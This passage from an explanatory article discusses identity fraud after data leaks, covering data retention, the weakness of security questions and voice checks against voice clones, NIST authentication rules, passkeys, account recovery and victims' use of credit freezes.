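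The American rule shows that investigators can manage with less data. Banks must keep a customer's name, birth date, address and identification number for five years after the account closes. For a driving licence or passport, they need only record the type of document, its number, where it was issued and any dates on it, according to eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*. A bank that relies on a licence can comply without keeping a picture of it, though some may keep one anyway to show an examiner that they made the check.

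Fraud teams have a better argument for keeping images. In the Hong Kong cases, a few gang members used their own or blended faces with many different people's identity cards. A bank can notice one face appearing under several names by comparing each new selfie with earlier applications, but only if it has kept the earlier images or data derived from them. One of those groups operated for about eight months, so a one-year retention limit would have covered all its applications, while a 30-day limit would have missed most of the repeats. Banks could lower the risk by storing face embeddings instead of photographs, but this wouldn't remove it, because researchers have reconstructed recognisable faces from embeddings.

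Victims may need the records too. Someone who disputes a loan two years after it was taken out would want the lender to produce the photograph on the forged licence. Authenticate's *Biometric Information Retention and Destruction Policy* has a separate rule that lets the company keep data for the length of a fraud investigation plus 180 days, and normally no more than three years after the last interaction. Rules like this let organisations keep records of suspicious cases and delete the rest.

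Bars and clubs make a similar argument about troublemakers. The Markup's *ID scanners can change how your local bar treats you* (2024) describes how venues using a scanning system called Patronscan can flag customers or ban them for years. Venues need a record of the people they ban, but that doesn't justify keeping records of everyone else. Even people who are banned may reasonably want to know who put them on the list and how to get off it.

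Developers of AI systems want to keep voices and faces for training, and some of the resulting products protect people, such as detectors of synthetic speech, which need recent examples of genuine and cloned voices. But the developer rarely needs to know whose voice it is. A company in Mercor's business could store recordings apart from names and identity documents, which would make a theft much less useful to an impersonator, although people often say their own name in an interview.

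Companies sometimes keep recordings in case they become useful. American regulators have limited this practice for children's data. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle charges that it had kept children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely and failed to honour parents' deletion requests. Deleting recordings may not be enough if a company has already trained a model on them, since a voice-cloning model may be able to imitate people in its training data. In 2021 the FTC made the photo app Everalbum delete both the pictures from deactivated accounts and the facial recognition models it had built with users' pictures.

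### People whose data has not leaked yet

Collecting and keeping less personal data can't retrieve what has already leaked, so it does almost nothing for someone whose birth date and Social Security number have been on sale for a decade.

Collecting and keeping less data mainly helps protect people whose data hasn't been stolen yet, and the kinds of data that thieves still lack about everyone else. About four million Americans turn 18 each year and start showing identity documents to landlords, banks and bars. Many older people have had their identifying numbers stolen, but not a clear recording of their voice or a scan of their current licence. A company that records its calls or archives its scans in 2026 creates copies of this missing data that thieves could steal.

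## Can identity checks stop relying on data that has leaked?

Organisations can still help people whose data leaked years ago if they stop accepting that data as proof of identity. A lender that no longer treats a birth date as evidence makes every stolen copy of it less useful, including copies nobody knows about. Neither deletion nor a breach notice can do that, which leads to an objection to blaming leaks at all:

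1. Many people and organisations know a person's birth date, face and voice, so these can never be secrets.
2. A leaked copy causes a loss only when somebody accepts it as proof.
3. An organisation can change its checks, but nobody can recall a leak or give a victim a new face.
4. The fault therefore lies with whoever accepts the data.

The argument is right about where effort helps most, because a bank that improves its check protects its customers against every past leak at once. But leaks can also do harm without any check. A sexualised deepfake humiliates its subject whether or not it fools anyone, and a leaked address may be all a violent former partner needs. The breached company can also still share the blame for fraud. If a thief needed both a stolen licence scan and a careless lender, the loss had two causes, and a court could divide responsibility for it between the company and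 the lender, as it would between two leaks.

### Security questions and voice checks

A security question works only if the customer knows the answer and a thief doesn't. That was a reasonable assumption when finding a stranger's mother's maiden name required a trip to a records office. Now the answer may be on a relative's public profile or in files stolen from another company that asked the same question.

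Banks adopted voice checks partly to solve this problem. HSBC UK (2021) said that telephone fraudsters steal or guess personal information to get through security. Its Voice ID system checked the caller's voice instead, which few thieves could imitate at the time. The bank estimated that the system, which 2.8 million customers used, had prevented almost £249 million of fraud in a year.

That advantage didn't last. In 2023 a journalist got into his own Lloyds account with a voice clone made from five minutes of speech, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*. A year later the American banking trade press described voice as one of the most vulnerable biometrics (ABA Banking Journal (2024)). Tests by Wang and colleagues have since shown that far less speech is enough.

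Banks have mostly added other checks alongside voice recognition. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* describes bankers working on extra verification steps. Some telephone carriers are trying to verify callers in the network before anyone answers (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). But Lloyds Bank still offers Voice ID on its website and tells customers that "only you" will be able to get into the account with your voice. If the voice check fails, staff can ask security questions instead. HSBC also relies on older checks. According to its *Voice ID*, customers enrol their voice by giving a telephone security number, and can reset a forgotten number by phone.

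### What the American guidelines now require

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the rules that federal agencies follow when they check identity online. Private companies can adopt them voluntarily. In July 2025 it published its first major revision since 2017, which added controls against deepfakes, according to NIST (2025). For people logging in to an existing account, NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* treats the common checks very differently:

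| Check | What a thief needs | NIST's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Password | The password, from a leak or a fake website | Allowed, but the service must reject new passwords that appear on a list of common or compromised ones |
| Security questions | Facts about the customer | The service must not prompt for them when people choose passwords |
| Voice match | A short recording | Banned |
| Face match | A photograph and a convincing live fake | Allowed only together with a physical authenticator, such as a phone, and with detection of fakes |
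| Code by text or phone call | The customer's phone number, or a customer who can be tricked into passing on the code | Restricted; the service must offer an alternative |
| Passkey | The customer's device and a way to unlock it | Allowed, and counts as resistant to phishing |

The password rule puts old leaks to good use. A collection like the one Pollock examined tells a service which passwords to refuse.

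### How a passkey ties a login to a device

A passkey is a cryptographic key that replaces a password. It works as follows:

1. When a customer registers, their phone creates a linked pair of keys for that website. It keeps the private key and sends the website the public one.
2. At each login, the website sends the phone a new random number.
3. The customer unlocks the key with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the phone signs the random number with it.
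4. The website checks the signature with the public key.

If thieves break into the website, they get only public keys, which can check signatures but can't create them. Recording a login doesn't help them either, because the next login will use a different random number.

The phone also links each key to the website's domain name, so a fake site with a similar address can't obtain a signature that the real site would accept. A code sent by text lacks this protection, because a customer can type it into the fake site and the thief can enter it on the real one seconds later.

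A login can still use a face or fingerprint, but the phone can do the comparison. NIST prefers this because a central system that compares everyone's faces is open to attack on a larger scale. A thief who has all six images from an IDScan.net record therefore cannot use them to log in with a passkey without the victim's phone.

Many passkeys can also be copied between a person's devices through an online account, which helps when a phone breaks. NIST accepts such copies except at its highest security level, where the key must never leave the device. Someone who takes over that online account may be able to take the passkeys too.

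### What happened after chip cards

Payment cards have already made this kind of change. A magnetic stripe holds the same data at every purchase, so anyone who copied it could make a working duplicate. A chip holds a secret key and uses it to compute a new code for each purchase, so records of past purchases are not enough to forge the card.

Alkarmi and colleagues estimate that the average victim's loss from identity theft fell sharply after American cards got chips, but the number of victims hardly changed. Thieves moved to online shopping, where a buyer types in the card number and nothing reads the chip.

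After the switch to chip cards, stolen card numbers remained useful wherever a seller still accepted them as proof. The timing of the switch depended on money, because whichever side had not adopted chips, the bank or the seller, had to pay for counterfeit fraud. If banks replace passwords and voice checks with passkeys, fraudsters will probably move to any route into an account that still accepts documents, faces or personal facts.

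### Lost phones and new customers

Account recovery is one such route. A customer who loses their only device needs another way in, and Saxe (2021), in *Account Recovery*, lists security questions, identity verification and help from a trusted intermediary among the usual methods. A thief can claim to have lost a phone too. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a thief has a 0.1% chance of defeating the passkey and a 30% chance of getting through recovery. If the two are independent, the chance of getting in by one route or the other is

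1 − (0.999 × 0.70) ≈ 30.1%

Passkeys hardly help against a thief who gets in through account recovery. NIST recommends that services encourage people to register at least two separate ways to log in, so that fewer of them need recovery.

Identity checks are harder to fix for a first account, because a new customer has no key that the bank recognises. NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* rules out knowledge of a Social Security number as evidence of identity, though services may still use knowledge questions in their fraud controls. Most remote checks then rely on a document and a face. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* lists, among other threats, a deepfake video of the person shown on a stolen driving licence, an attack that a buyer of IDScan.net's files could attempt.

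A fraudster can bypass the camera with an injection attack, in which software feeds forged video straight into the checking system. NIST requires services to look for virtual cameras and signs of manipulation, and staff on video calls must ask for unpredictable movements, but it still considers every type of remote check "in some way vulnerable". The Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against NIST's guidelines, has added injection detection to its criteria, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

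NIST's minimum standards give a rough idea of the remaining risk. A document check may accept up to 10% of false documents, and a face check must accept fewer than 7% of spoofing attempts. If the two are independent, a thief who tries once with each of 10,000 stolen licences could open as many as

10,000 × 0.10 × 0.07 = 70 accounts

Other fraud controls should stop some of these. But the 7% limit applies to tests of fakes presented to a camera. For injected video, NIST sets no maximum and only requires services to measure how many forgeries they miss and give client organisations the figure on request.

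A code sent by post can help. NIST lets services at its two lower assurance levels verify an applicant with a code sent to a confirmed postal address or phone number. A leaked licence scan may reveal the address, but it doesn't give a thief access to the letterbox. Waiting for the letter would annoy customers who want an account today, and the method fails against a thief who lives in the same house.

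Stricter checks also shut out some honest people. NIST lists those who may need help, including older and disabled people, homeless people, people with little access to computing devices and people who have already suffered identity theft. Services should offer them a trusted referee, a trained person who can judge the case when the normal process fails. Services also have to provide an alternative to biometrics at login, and shouldn't stop family members from registering the same phone. These exceptions are necessary, but fraudsters can ask for them too, and NIST warns that staff may collude with fraudsters.

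### Relatives and colleagues

No standard governs what a frightened relative accepts as proof of a caller's identity. In a case reported in August 2026, a 67-year-old man in Kolkata sent 95,990 rupees (roughly US$1,000) to a caller who sounded exactly like an acquaintance and described a medical emergency. He discovered the fraud when he contacted the real acquaintance (Seth, 2026, *When your voice is no longer proof*). Organisations are exposed in the same way. Fraudsters used AI impersonation to take €95 million from the Italian bank Fideuram (McConvey, 2026, *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud*).

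Benda (2026) told the US Senate's Aging Committee that people can no longer treat seeing or hearing someone as proof of identity, and that caller ID may show a bank's correct name and number even when the call is fraudulent. Seth advises hanging up and calling back on a number already saved in the phone. This tests whether the person controls a particular phone line, which a voice clone can't provide. A company can require a call-back for large payments, but a family can only agree on it beforehand and hope that somebody remembers during an emergency.

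Following the chip-card precedent, institutions could be made to pay when a customer is tricked into sending money. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers deceived into making domestic bank transfers, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. Both banks therefore have a reason to question an unusual payment, even though neither can hear the scammer's cloned voice.

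### What victims do for themselves

American breach notices usually advise people to watch their credit files or restrict access to them. In October 2012 South Carolina's tax agency announced that a hacker had stolen 3.8 million Social Security numbers and details of 3.3 million bank accounts. Mikhed and Vogan (2017), in *How Data Breaches Affect Consumer Credit*, compared residents' credit records with those of people in Georgia and North Carolina, whom the breach had barely touched. The odds of adopting each form of protection rose sharply at the time of the breach:

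| Protection | What it does | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Credit monitoring | Tells the person about changes to their credit file | 48 times |
| Credit freeze | Stops lenders from seeing the file, which usually blocks new loans | 34 times |
| Initial fraud alert | Made lenders take extra steps to verify an applicant, for 90 days | 5 times |
| Opt-out | Stops unsolicited credit and insurance offers | 3 times |

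These increases started from almost nothing. About 29% of residents with a credit file took up monitoring, which the state offered free and advertised heavily. Freezes were also free, but the state gave them little publicity, and far fewer people used them. So the most popular protection reports fraud after it has started. Sign-ups for most services returned to normal within about two quarters. People in neighbouring states who saw the same television news took almost no protective steps.

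The study also found no rise in extended fraud alerts, which require a police or identity theft report. This suggests that few thieves used the data to open accounts in the first two years, although many victims never file such a report.

The Equifax breach of 2017 led to a similar response. Blascak and Toh (2026), in *Does Experience Matter?*, found that the share of people with an active freeze at Equifax rose from 0.7% before the announcement to only 2.8% afterwards. Among people who had previously reported serious fraud, it rose from 3.8% to 6.4%. New freezes stayed above their old level until the data ended in late 2018, longer than in South Carolina.

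Cost explains some of this, since many states allowed fees for freezes until a federal law made them free in September 2018. Some people didn't know freezes existed, and others may have judged, with some reason, that their risk was small. A system that relies on victims to act leaves most of them unprotected. A freeze also does nothing to stop a scammer who calls a grandparent using a cloned voice, or a thief who takes over an existing account.

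The organisations that accept proof of identity should therefore bear most of the burden. They see attempted fraud, can change a check for millions of people at once, and can refuse doubtful applications. Victims can reasonably take small steps, such as registering a second device, when someone makes them easy.

One way to shift the burden would be to freeze every credit file by default and let people lift the freeze when they want to borrow. Blascak and Toh found that people who froze their files had fewer accounts and credit inquiries than others but no worse credit scores. But those people chose a freeze, and a default would also cover people who borrow often or apply for credit in a hurry. A default freeze would also need a reliable way to lift it. If a credit agency lifted it for anyone who knew a birth date and a Social Security number, thieves could again use stolen data to borrow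 in someone else's name.
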